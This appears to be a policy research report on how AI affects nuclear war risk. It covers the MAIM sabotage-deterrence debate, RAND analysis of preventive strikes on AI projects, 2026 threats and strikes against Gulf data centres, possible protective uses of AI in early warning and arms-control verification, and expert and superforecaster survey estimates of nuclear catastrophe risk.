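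The power grid is a weak comparison, because a blackout is obvious to everyone, while full automation of AI research would happen inside a company's computers. Outsiders could measure a data centre's electricity use but not how many decisions people still make there. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Spies could miss a breakthrough or mistake a large but ordinary project for a dangerous one, and either error could be disastrous.

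Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years, and that earlier red lines could leave a wider margin. They add that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but this is a reason to improve observation and doesn't show that threats of sabotage would work when observation is poor.

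### Dispersed computing

An attacker also has little reason to strike unless doing so would set the project back. MIRI doubts that sabotage could reliably stop progress, and Mueller expects that a few small physical strikes would not cripple America's large AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects are easy to disrupt, and that fragile supply chains would let powerful states cut off the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project and its supply chain would take time and slow the project down.

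A simple calculation shows what a partial strike would gain. If the remaining work would take $T$ months with all of a project's computing power, and a strike destroys a fraction $f$ of it, the delay is

$$D = T\,\frac{f}{1-f}$$

assuming that the work slows in proportion and the victim rebuilds nothing. Destroying half the computing power delays a project that has a year left by a year, but delays one that has two months left by only two months. Destroying a tenth would gain about six weeks in the first case and one week in the second. A company could also keep copies of its models elsewhere, so a strike might stop further training without removing what the company had already built.

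An early strike therefore gains more time than a late one, which gives leaders a reason to attack before they have clear evidence, when they are more likely to be wrong about the threat. The formula also shows why dispersing a project's computers protects it, since an attacker who can reach only a small part of them gains almost nothing.

However, better security could also increase the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Protection against hackers would remove the forms of attack least likely to start a war, so it would make nuclear use less likely only if leaders then gave up on attacking instead of turning to missiles.

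### The cost of attacking a nuclear power

Even an effective strike might not be worth the risk of retaliation, and leaders who understood this might tolerate a rival's lead for longer than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to a related criticism by saying that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or on knowing who carried out an attack, because the aim is to disable the project. This is true of the threat itself, but the attacker still has to worry about retaliation by the victim. That worry may be small for secret sabotage, but it would be very large for missile strikes on American or Chinese territory. The threat is therefore least believable against a well-protected project, which is the case where the proposal most depends on it.

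The threat might also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. They also call sabotage threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the real aggression, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also argue that the threats would help even against a determined state, which would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous ways of doing research. If it ignored repeated warnings and milder attacks, its rivals would learn how far it meant to go.

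The dispute over who is the aggressor matters for escalation. If Chinese leaders saw an attack on an American data centre as self-defence, and American leaders saw it as unprovoked, each side would feel justified in escalating. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), restates the argument starting with what China would expect from an American superintelligence. China would have to act on that expectation before anyone could test it.

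The argument for MAIM is persuasive about espionage and minor sabotage, which governments already have good reasons to attempt. It is much less persuasive about MAIM's stability, which would require inspections and agreed limits. Hostile states would struggle to negotiate these, and any that succeeded would have less need for MAIM's threats.

### RAND on when leaders would strike

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, deals more with when leaders would attack than with what states should threaten. According to Import AI, it sets out four variables: the expected change in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

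The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the first state to keep its lead. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up. Leaders would also have to believe they could stop the rival without starting a general war. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who believed all this might risk an attack.

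To order a strike, leaders must think AGI powerful enough to justify a huge risk, but also think the rival's project fragile enough to stop and the rival restrained enough not to escalate. These beliefs are hard to hold together, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. However, leaders who badly want a strike to work may persuade themselves that it will.

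Mueller describes three kinds of methods a state can use to prevent an attack on its AI projects. It can protect them so that an attack would fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure rivals so that they see less need to attack. These methods can conflict. Sharing technology, for example, may calm a rival but also helps it attack. Threats work poorly against an attacker that expects to stay anonymous, although Washington would find out who had bombed American data centres. Threatening to damage only the attacker's AI industry in return may not deter a state that is losing the AI race, because it might gladly accept the exchange.

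He is more positive about resilience, meaning spare capacity and the ability to rebuild. It slows AI development somewhat, but gives a state little extra power to attack anyone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy centred on resilience and modelled on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter of RAND's project on the geopolitics of AGI, calls MAIM compelling but also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, over threats of attack.

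MAIM and the RAND strategy therefore give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want projects to remain vulnerable, to deter anyone from seeking dominance, while Frelinger and Mueller want them to be able to survive an attack, so that rivals have little to gain from one. Resilience lowers the temptation to strike, but it doesn't ease a rival's fear of what the project might produce. If that fear is strong enough, the rival may look for targets other than data centres.

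### Strikes on nuclear programmes

The nearest historical comparison is with attempts to stop other states from building nuclear weapons.

| Case | What the attacker did | The target's nuclear weapons | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | None | Iraq started a larger, secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor in the eastern desert | None | Syria did not retaliate |
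| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | None | Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base, and a longer war came in 2026 |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack but decided against it | None before October 1964 | China tested its first bomb |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack but did not carry it out | A small arsenal | The two countries opened talks |

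None of the three strikes led to nuclear use, but in each one a nuclear-armed state attacked a state that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China in 1969 was the only target in the table that already had a nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union held back. Soviet leaders had other reasons for caution, including American disapproval and the prospect of a long war with an enormous neighbour, so the case is only weak evidence that nuclear weapons protect a programme from attack.

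The American decision not to strike China's nuclear program fits RAND's variables well. Officials asked Moscow about acting together but got no encouragement. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of a strike, and that China could rebuild whatever the United States destroyed.

The Syrian case shows how two governments can keep a strike from escalating. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, which made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate. Two governments might also keep quiet about secret sabotage of an AI project, but they could hardly hide a strike on data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

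Other differences make strikes on AI projects less attractive than strikes on nuclear ones. Osirak was one building with a recognisable purpose, but the computers that train a dangerous AI also run businesses and hospitals, and copies of the AI can be stored anywhere. A nuclear test also reveals that a state has succeeded, and AGI may have no equivalent. But the only state with AGI might go on to dominate others, while a state's first few bombs mainly allow it to deter them. A rival that believed this would have a stronger motive to strike than Israel or the United States had in these cases, and less time to decide.

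### Threats and attacks by late 2026

The closest thing to an official threat came from Iran during its war with the United States and Israel. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a general in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, threatened Stargate UAE in a video published on 3 April 2026. Stargate UAE is a $30 billion AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning* reported that the Emirates were preparing air defences around the site. W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reported that the Guards had also named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets".

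Iran had already shown that it could carry out such threats. On 1 March its drones hit Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Asia Society counts three damaged sites, and Small Wars Journal reports that the strikes disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing services in the Gulf for more than 24 hours.

*Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the threat was conditional on the United States attacking Iranian power plants. Iran was trying to deter or punish a wartime enemy by hitting something valuable, rather than to stop anyone from developing AGI, the purpose that MAIM describes.

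The attacks are still good evidence that data centres are easy to hit and that governments now regard them as military targets. They also show that a state can damage American computing power without striking the United States. If American companies train their most advanced models abroad, a rival could attack those sites with less fear of nuclear retaliation. That would make a strike more likely, but each strike would probably be less likely to lead to nuclear war than one on American soil.

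## How AI could make nuclear war less likely

AI could lower the risk of nuclear war by catching false alarms, helping leaders find a way out of a crisis and making arms-control agreements easier to check. Most of these uses are proposals or early experiments, and several would work only if a rival trusted them. A state could adopt others on its own, such as using AI to repair faults in its command network.

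Geist and Lohn set out an early version of this argument in 2018. More reliable warning would make a policy of launch on warning less dangerous. Better intelligence would also make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, so the United States could reassure its allies with fewer weapons, which would give its rivals less to fear. Geist and Lohn set three conditions: every state has similar access to intelligence, rivals really have benign intentions, and officials have good reason to trust the system. The condition about intentions is the hardest to meet, because states with benign intentions need the least help avoiding war.

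### Uses discussed at the February 2026 roundtable

On 10 February 2026 more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion and includes a background paper by Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the American Joint Staff. Participants thought the risk of using AI in nuclear systems depends on the task, so they saw little use in being for or against it as a whole. The table combines their views with Long's.

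| Use of AI | Possible benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Predicting breakdowns, keeping track of weapons | Low |
| Routing messages | Restoring links after an attack | Low |
| Planning | Fewer mistakes about targets | Fairly low |
| Early warning | Faster and fuller assessment of an alarm | Modest, in Long's view; some participants feared accidental errors |
| Advice to a president | Quicker information, more options | Rises as the system moves from finding facts to recommending actions |
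| Redirecting weapons during a war | Fewer weapons needed for the same targets | High |

The report recommends starting with the safer tasks, along with sorting satellite images, finding software flaws and supporting verification. It also warns of "function creep", in which software that sorts images, for example, could gradually start to judge which ones show preparations for an attack. It therefore recommends new tests and a new approval before a tool takes on a riskier job.

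### Fewer false alarms

The United States already automates much of the processing of its infrared and radar warnings. Long thinks AI could add data from past missile launches and intelligence on how ready an enemy's forces are. He thinks the danger of an AI false alarm is modest compared with the danger in the present system. His opinion is informed, but nobody has published a measurement to support it.

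Measuring an improvement is difficult because serious false alarms are rare. If they occur at random, at an average of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Before a quiet period can show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, this chance has to fall to 5%, which takes

$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Operators would have to run a system for about 90 years without a serious false alarm to show, from its operating record alone, that it gives one less than once in 30 years. Engineers can instead test the software on decades of recorded sensor data and run it beside the old system before anyone relies on it. These tests could show that it would have dismissed past false alarms, but they couldn't show how it would treat an attack designed to fool it.

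Geist and Lohn worry about that kind of attack. A rival might believe it had found a pattern of launches that the AI would classify as harmless, and so be more willing to strike. This is another reason to keep the raw data available to officers. In most ways, though, a rival should want the system to work, since a false alarm could lead Russia to destroy American cities. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but it never opened.

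### More time and better options for leaders

Faster analysis gives a president more time only if the deadline for a decision doesn't change. One panellist at the roundtable argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy between people leaves room for restraint.

AI could also change which options leaders see. American presidents now have a reference binder called the "Black Book". Long describes a gradual path from putting the same pages on a tablet to software that guesses what the president wants to know, and then recommends actions. He thinks each step probably adds risk, even though each seems reasonable.

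In an essay for RUSI, Keay argues for using AI well before a crisis. Nuclear strategy rests on a few historical crises and a limited number of wargames, whereas a group of specialised models could examine millions of scenarios and show where escalation tends to get out of control. He thinks refusing to use such tools is also a risk. His argument is good for peacetime planning, when people have months to question the results. The evidence for using AI advice during a crisis is much weaker, because small changes in wording can make a model much more cautious or aggressive.

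Geist and Lohn suggest that a state could even give its rival a copy of its AI adviser. The rival would then know what was likely to provoke a nuclear response, which could make miscalculation almost impossible. But the rival might also go as far as it could without provoking one, or search the software for weaknesses. The copy also couldn't show whether the president would follow its advice.

### Checking arms-control agreements from space

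Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose a replacement for New START that satellites could verify, because Russia opposes inspections on its territory. Each side would help the other's satellites by opening silo doors as they passed, painting codes on bombers and mobile launchers, and uncovering the front of a chosen missile so that the other side could count the cones that hold its warheads.

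Under the proposal, AI would mainly watch air bases. An algorithm has already detected aircraft in satellite radar images of the Russian base at Dyagilevo and classified them by type. Similar software would count bombers by radar at night and through cloud, then direct a sharper camera to read their codes when the sky cleared. The Dyagilevo work shows that the method is possible, but it didn't test the algorithm against a state trying to deceive it.

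Remote checks disrupt a base less than visits do, so an agreement could allow more of them. Suppose that a state secretly adds warheads to 5% of its missiles, and that checking one of these missiles always reveals the cheating. Twenty random checks a year would have a 64% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95²⁰), and 60 would have a 95% chance. However, satellites can't tell a real warhead from a decoy, so they can establish only the largest number a missile might carry. Warheads in storage are even harder to monitor.

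Neither government would have to trust the other's AI, because each could use its own satellites and software. Commercial images would also let a government publish evidence of cheating without revealing what its spy satellites can detect. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that states could prove their compliance without a treaty by releasing data that anyone can check. This would be useful for weapons that are hard to hide, but a state could leave out data on anything it wants to conceal.

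Most of the benefit would come from satellites, cooperation and existing software, so it would remain even if AI stayed at its late-2026 level. Only later improvements in the software would count as a protective effect of advanced AI.

### How verification can help an attacker

Information that proves compliance can also show an enemy where to aim. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls this a trade-off between transparency and security, and proposes three tests for any new monitoring technology:

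- Can a state use it from outside, without the other side's permission? If so, an agreement gives away nothing new.
- Can the monitoring state limit what it collects, and prove that it has done so?
- Does the technology make it easier to hide weapons? If so, an agreement needs more intrusive checks.

AI that analyses satellite images does well on the first test but badly on the second, because a government would struggle to prove what the software found without revealing how it works. It may also do badly on the third, since AI can help design decoys. The article is rather pessimistic about emerging technology as a whole, because states may refuse better monitoring if they fear it will expose new weaknesses.

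An agreement on mobile launchers, for example, could reduce the problem, because inspectors need to count them only occasionally, while an attacker needs to know where they are now. Morić and Korda therefore propose that launchers display markings at base but not on patrol. This protects the launchers less than it seems, because years of old pictures can reveal how they usually move. AI is well suited to finding such patterns, which Cold War plans for destroying Soviet launchers already partly relied on. China, which depends on hiding its weapons, would have good reason to refuse.

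### Crisis communication and translation

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach Kennedy. The two governments set up a hotline the next year. AI could help keep such links working by finding a working route when others fail. The Federation of American Scientists counts strengthening communications among the safer uses of AI, citing CATALINK, a proposed emergency network for leaders of nuclear-armed states. The new channel between the United States and China for AI incidents is another such link.

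Machine translation could save minutes when no interpreter is available. No published test appears to measure how well it conveys threats and concessions between nuclear-armed governments, and even a literally correct translation may be misunderstood. In 1956 Khrushchev boasted that communism would outlive capitalism, and many Americans took his interpreter's literal translation, "We will bury you," as a threat. A useful system would flag phrases that the other side might misread. Each government would probably insist on using its own system, seeing the original text beside the translation, and being able to verify the sender.

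### Safety reviews of command networks

Using AI to review NC3 requires less trust from rivals than the other uses described here, because each state can look for faults in its own network. AI systems can already find software flaws. Scharre and Depp mention the Pentagon's work on NC3 cybersecurity, but its results are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws it has found or repaired. Long says AI could also help prevent handling errors like those of 2007, when the US Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country.

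An attacker can use the same tools to look for weaknesses. Defenders have an advantage because they can read their own code and work on it for years before a crisis. But if an attacker could find 30 flaws and the defenders repaired 90% of them, three would remain, and the attacker might need only one. An AI system with access to the network's code would also be a new target for spies, so it would have to review the code on isolated computers. A rival would benefit from the repairs too, even if it never learned about them, because a fault in one country's network can kill people in another.

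### Designing and monitoring agreements

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt names AI inspections and automated negotiation among the most promising tools for preventing war. An AI inspector could examine a secret site and reveal only whether the state was keeping its promise. This could solve the problem Japan had in 1904, when it couldn't prove its strength without giving away its plan. Both sides would first have to be sure nobody had tampered with the inspector, and Cotton-Barratt thinks the world is a long way from that kind of trust in AI arbiters.

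Even with better software, states in an automated negotiation would still have a reason to exaggerate. Telling an AI mediator their limits in confidence makes honesty safer, but each may still hope to get a better bargain by overstating its demands. In Fearon's example, both states prefer peace if state A gets between 50% and 70% of the territory. If A claimed that it needed at least 60%, and B that it could give up no more than 58%, the mediator would report that no deal was possible, although one was.

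It may be more realistic to use AI to monitor a simple rule, such as an agreement to keep nuclear cruise missiles away from a rival's mobile launchers. Such an agreement would make a disarming strike harder. In the RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe, one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby can cover the area where a launcher might be, while covering it with the largest American submarine warheads takes three, given a ten-minute flight. One group at Geist and Lohn's workshops suggested that an AI system could itself be the arms-control regime, judging violations without human input. A powerful state could still ignore the system's rulings, as it could ignore a human court's.

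### A settlement that shares AI's benefits and power

Rivals could also agree on how to divide the benefits of AI. Cotton-Barratt argues that these could be large enough for some division to leave every nuclear-armed state better off than a war would. He wants states to share power as well as wealth, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake and wouldn't accept money instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous AI development but keep today's safe uses. If either arrangement lasted, states would have less reason to fear a sudden loss of power.

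States might not agree on what is fair, and a leader who expects to win the race has little reason to share. A state could also break the deal once it was far enough ahead. Verification would be harder than for missiles. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the conflict between openness and secrecy is worst when permitted and forbidden activities take place in the same facility. A data centre can do both kinds of work on the same chips, whereas a missile silo has one obvious purpose. A settlement over AI would also leave the disputes over Kashmir and Taiwan unresolved, so it would remove more of the risk that comes from AI than of the risk that would exist anyway.

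### One state's dominance

Nuclear rivalry could also end if AI made one state strong enough to disarm all the others, or to persuade them to give up their weapons. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, calls this a massive gamble. A first strike that destroyed 95% of a country's warheads would still leave China with about 31 and Russia with about 220. Most leaders would want a certainty of success that AI can't give them.

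A bid for dominance could also cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Suppose nuclear rivalry carries a 0.1% chance of war each year. Ending it 70 years early would avoid about a 7% chance of war, so a bid with a 10% chance of starting one would make the world less safe. The best opportunity would come if AI advanced too quickly for rivals to adapt, a possibility Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed with their interviewer, Rodriguez. But frightened rivals might attack during that time. If the bid succeeded, nobody could stop the winner from abusing its power.

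### Whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall

The evidence that AI would increase the risk of nuclear war on balance is mostly arguments and expert opinion, such as Singer's in AI Frontiers. Participants in the 2017 RAND workshops generally agreed that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040. The case that AI would reduce the risk on balance starts from the poor record of existing warning systems and the errors people make under stress. Geist and Lohn expect AI to eventually make fewer mistakes than people, though they can't say when. Participants in the 2026 roundtable did not agree on whether AI would make the nuclear world safer.

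Over the next two decades or so, AI seems more likely to raise the risk of nuclear war than to lower it, but its net effect over the whole century is unclear. The harms could come first because a state can frighten its rivals on its own, even with a tracking system that doesn't work. A shared verification system would reassure rivals only after they had agreed to it and seen it work, perhaps for years. Repairs to command networks could help sooner because a state can make them without anyone else's consent.

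Cotton-Barratt also expects the dangers to arrive before strong and trusted tools, and wants developers to speed up work on the protective ones. He thinks a lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, but is wary of a temporary pause because some states might keep working in secret, or progress might be more explosive afterwards. A well-timed pause could still be useful if leaders used it to reach a common understanding of the dangers.

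## What experts and forecasters have estimated

Nobody appears to have surveyed experts directly on how much of the risk of nuclear war comes from AI. The closest evidence is a 2024 survey about a policy that would limit AI in nuclear command systems. The median nuclear expert thought the policy would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut the risk by 7%. These figures cover only one policy, so AI's total share of the risk could be much larger or somewhat smaller.

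### The total risk

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with Open Nuclear Network, a programme of PAX sapiens. Between March and August 2024, the researchers questioned 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters. They defined a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. In a separate sample of 401 members of the public, the median was 10%.

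Individual answers varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. Respondents with high forecasts pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low forecasts stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would probably take attacks on several major cities.

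These forecasts, made in 2024, reflect whatever AI progress the respondents expected. Williams and colleagues did not ask them to estimate the risk without further AI progress, so AI's share can't be calculated from the totals.

In 1997 the political scientist Philip Tetlock questioned 11 nuclear experts, and in 2005 the Lugar Survey questioned 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security. The 2022 forecasting tournament asked about a much larger disaster, in which nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity.

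| Survey | Event | Median forecast | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Lugar Survey, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 tournament, 12 experts | A tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
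| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The two groups of superforecasters gave estimates that are hard to reconcile. The 2022 group gave a 1.8% chance to a war that kills about 800 million people, but the 2024 group gave only 1% to one that kills 10 million. The 2022 question covered five more years, which explains only a small part of the gap. The groups had different members, and even the best forecasters' estimates evidently depend a good deal on who answers and how the question is asked.

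It is also hard to say which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months, and that record may not carry over to forecasts about the next 20 years. Experts know more about nuclear forces but are less used to working with probabilities. One respondent took a rate of 0.04 nuclear accidents a year and concluded that there was a 21.7% chance of an accidental nuclear detonation by 2030, although none of the past accidents had caused one. Williams and colleagues also asked everyone to predict the experts' median forecast. The third of experts whose predictions were least accurate had a median forecast of 25% for a catastrophe, compared with 2% for the most accurate third. This is only weak evidence against the highest forecasts, because people tend to assume that others agree with them.

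The historical record is also inconclusive. The frequency of nuclear close calls in published lists ranges from about one every two years to one every 24 years, partly because the compilers define "close call" differently.

### Wars, false alarms and submarines

Respondents also said how their forecasts would change if they learned that a particular event would happen by 2030. These answers show roughly how much of the forecast depends on each event. For example, the median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance, and would multiply the forecast of a catastrophe by 2.3 on learning of one, from 5% to 11.5%. Since the 5% averages over both possibilities, the forecast without an invasion would be

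$$\frac{5\% - 0.25 \times 11.5\%}{0.75} \approx 2.8\%$$

which is 43% lower. The table repeats this calculation for other events. The last two columns come from this arithmetic and don't appear in the survey. "War" here means more than 500 deaths in fighting between the two sides in one year.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance and factor | Superforecasters: chance and factor | Fall if ruled out, experts | Fall if ruled out, superforecasters |
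|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25%, × 2.3 | 19%, × 1.9 | 43% | 21% |
| War between Russia and a NATO state other than the US | 10%, × 3 | 5.5%, × 1.9 | 22% | 5% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25%, × 1.5 | 30%, × 1.2 | 17% | 9% |
| War between Russia and the US | 5%, × 3.1 | 1.8%, × 2.8 | 11% | 3% |
| War between India and Pakistan | 20%, × 1.4 | 6.5%, × 1 | 10% | 0% |
| Inadvertent nuclear detonation | 1.3%, × 3 | 0.1%, × 3 | 3% | 0.2% |

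The results are rough because they combine medians from separate questions and because only 36 experts estimated how a Taiwan invasion would change the risk. Respondents could also have raised their forecasts because they saw an event as a sign of a more hostile world, so the reductions in risk overstate what preventing the event alone would achieve. The reductions also overlap, so they can't be added together.

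AI could affect every row of this table, so a respondent who thinks mainly about wars between states isn't necessarily giving AI a small share of the risk.

Williams and colleagues also asked about one of AI's possible effects on retaliatory forces. Respondents were told to suppose that by 2030 a panel of experts would judge the missile submarines of China, Russia or the United States to be significantly less reliable for retaliation than in 2024, because of better detection. The median respondent in both groups wouldn't have changed their forecast.

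This is some evidence against the view that any progress in finding submarines is dangerous, but the question would have counted a fall of a quarter in military experts' confidence, which is far short of an ability to sink every submarine at once. A fall for only the least reliable of the three fleets would have been enough, and China keeps most of its warheads on land. The question also stopped at 2030, while an Australian National University analysis that the survey gave respondents as background projects that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s. Respondents could reasonably have been unworried by a modest decline by 2030 and still feared a breakthrough later.

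### A policy on AI in command systems

In the second part of the survey, respondents estimated how much six general policies would reduce the risk. One concerned AI. Under this policy, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) would:

- agree on a framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command systems (NC3), covering how often a system makes errors, how transparent it is, how well it does what its users intend, how vulnerable it is to cyberattack, how important its task is and how much it does on its own
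- decide which uses count as high-risk, and declare a moratorium on them by 1 January 2027
- begin talks on reducing the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks on NC3.

The five states could still use AI in NC3 for anything they had not agreed to call high-risk. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would have no obligations.

Williams and colleagues received usable answers from 94 experts, whose median estimate was that the policy would cut the risk by 20%. The middle half of the experts estimated cuts between 4% and 40%. Among 37 superforecasters, the median estimate was a 7% cut, and the middle half estimated cuts between 2% and 17%. About 78% of the experts and 86% of the superforecasters thought the policy would reduce the risk at least slightly, and the rest expected no effect.

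Nobody in the final data thought a moratorium would increase the risk, partly because Williams and colleagues treated that answer as an error unless the respondent's written reasons supported it. This sensibly catches typing mistakes, but it could also have removed a few people who really believed a moratorium would do harm, for instance by delaying software that catches false alarms.

The experts' median estimates were a 5% risk and a 20% cut, but their median cut in percentage points was 0.5 rather than 1, because the medians come from different people. Suppose one expert starts from a 1% risk and expects a 20% cut, a second starts from 5% and expects 10%, and a third starts from 20% and expects 40%. The median risk is 5% and the median cut is 20%, but the cuts in percentage points are 0.2, 0.5 and 8, with a median of 0.5. Among superforecasters, the median cut was 0.04 points, about a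 twelfth of the experts'. The two groups therefore disagree much more about how much risk AI in NC3 adds than about its share of the total.

The next table compares the AI policy with the other five.

| Policy | Median cut, experts | Median cut, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis network linking leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by each nuclear-armed state of how its own systems could cause a mistaken launch | 20% | 10% |
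| The AI framework and moratorium | 20% | 7% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the nuclear test ban | 10% | 5% |
| The US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% |
| A treaty to stop making nuclear material for weapons | 9% | 3% |
| The six cuts added together | 94% | 43% |
| All six policies at once, as respondents estimated | 50% | 42% |

Experts thought all six policies together would remove about half the risk, although their estimates for the individual policies add up to 94%. This is partly because some of the policies would prevent the same wars. The experts may also have overestimated the effect of each policy when they considered it alone. If so, their 20% for AI is too high, and the superforecasters may have been more careful, since their smaller estimates add up almost exactly to their figure for all six.

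The median expert gave the AI policy a 20% chance of being in place by January 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it 9%. Assuming a $500 million campaign to get it adopted, the estimates rose to 30% and 12%.

### What the policy implies about AI's share

If the policy removed all of AI's contribution to nuclear risk and did nothing else, the median expert's answer would mean that AI accounts for 20% of the risk. In reality the policy would remove only part of that contribution, and it might also reduce risks unrelated to AI. Let $g$ be AI's gross share of the risk, $e$ the fraction of that share which the policy removes, and $b$ the fraction of the total risk that it removes in other ways. Then

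$$\text{cut} = g \times e + b \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{\text{cut} - b}{e}$$

The survey gives the cut but has no questions about $e$ or $b$, so the shares below are illustrative calculations rather than respondents' estimates.

| Assumption about the policy | Share from the experts' 20% | Share from the superforecasters' 7% |
|---|---|---|
| It removes all AI risk and nothing else | 20% | 7% |
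| It removes half of AI risk and nothing else | 40% | 14% |
| It removes a quarter of AI risk and nothing else | 80% | 28% |
| It removes all AI risk, but half of the cut has nothing to do with AI | 10% | 3.5% |

AI's true share of nuclear risk could easily be higher than 20%, because the policy doesn't address most of the ways AI could contribute to that risk. It doesn't cover preventive war, strikes on data centres, or AI that tracks submarines or chooses conventional targets. Even within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), it binds only five of the nine nuclear-armed states, and it would be hard to verify. A respondent could therefore have answered 20% while believing that AI accounted for most nuclear risk.

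Even so, 20% is not necessarily a minimum, because the policy could also reduce the risk in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Officials from five rival states would have to discuss how their command systems can fail, which might reveal old dangers and build habits of communication that help in a crisis. Williams and colleagues told respondents to leave out anything the policy would merely reveal about relations between the states, but benefits caused by the talks would still count.

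The answers also use a different baseline, because a moratorium would cover high-risk AI that armed forces had already adopted, while AI's share, as defined here, includes only what comes after late 2026. Part of the estimated reduction in risk could therefore come from AI that isn't counted in that share. The survey covers only the years to 2045, which leaves out more than half of the years to 2100. In those later years, AI could be much more capable or its protective uses better established.

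A smaller problem has the opposite effect. When the experts forecast 5%, they may already have allowed for some chance that governments would adopt the policy. If they assumed a 20% chance, the cut in risk relative to a world certain not to have the policy would be about 24%.

The respondents' other answers are another reason for caution. Ruling out an inadvertent detonation before 2030 would lower the median expert's forecast by about 3%. At a constant rate, the reduction would be roughly 10% over the whole period to 2045, or under 1% for the superforecasters. Both groups expected a larger reduction from the AI policy, even though its main benefit would presumably be preventing mistaken launches. They may have expected AI errors to become more common after 2030, or thought that bad advice from AI could also lead to deliberate attacks. A quarter of the experts were also much more worried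 than the median, giving an inadvertent detonation by 2030 a chance of 10% or more. But some respondents may have credited the policy with a larger effect than their other forecasts support because they were worried about AI.

The description they read might have encouraged this, because it called today's AI systems error-prone and their decision-making largely inscrutable but didn't mention that AI might also improve warning systems.

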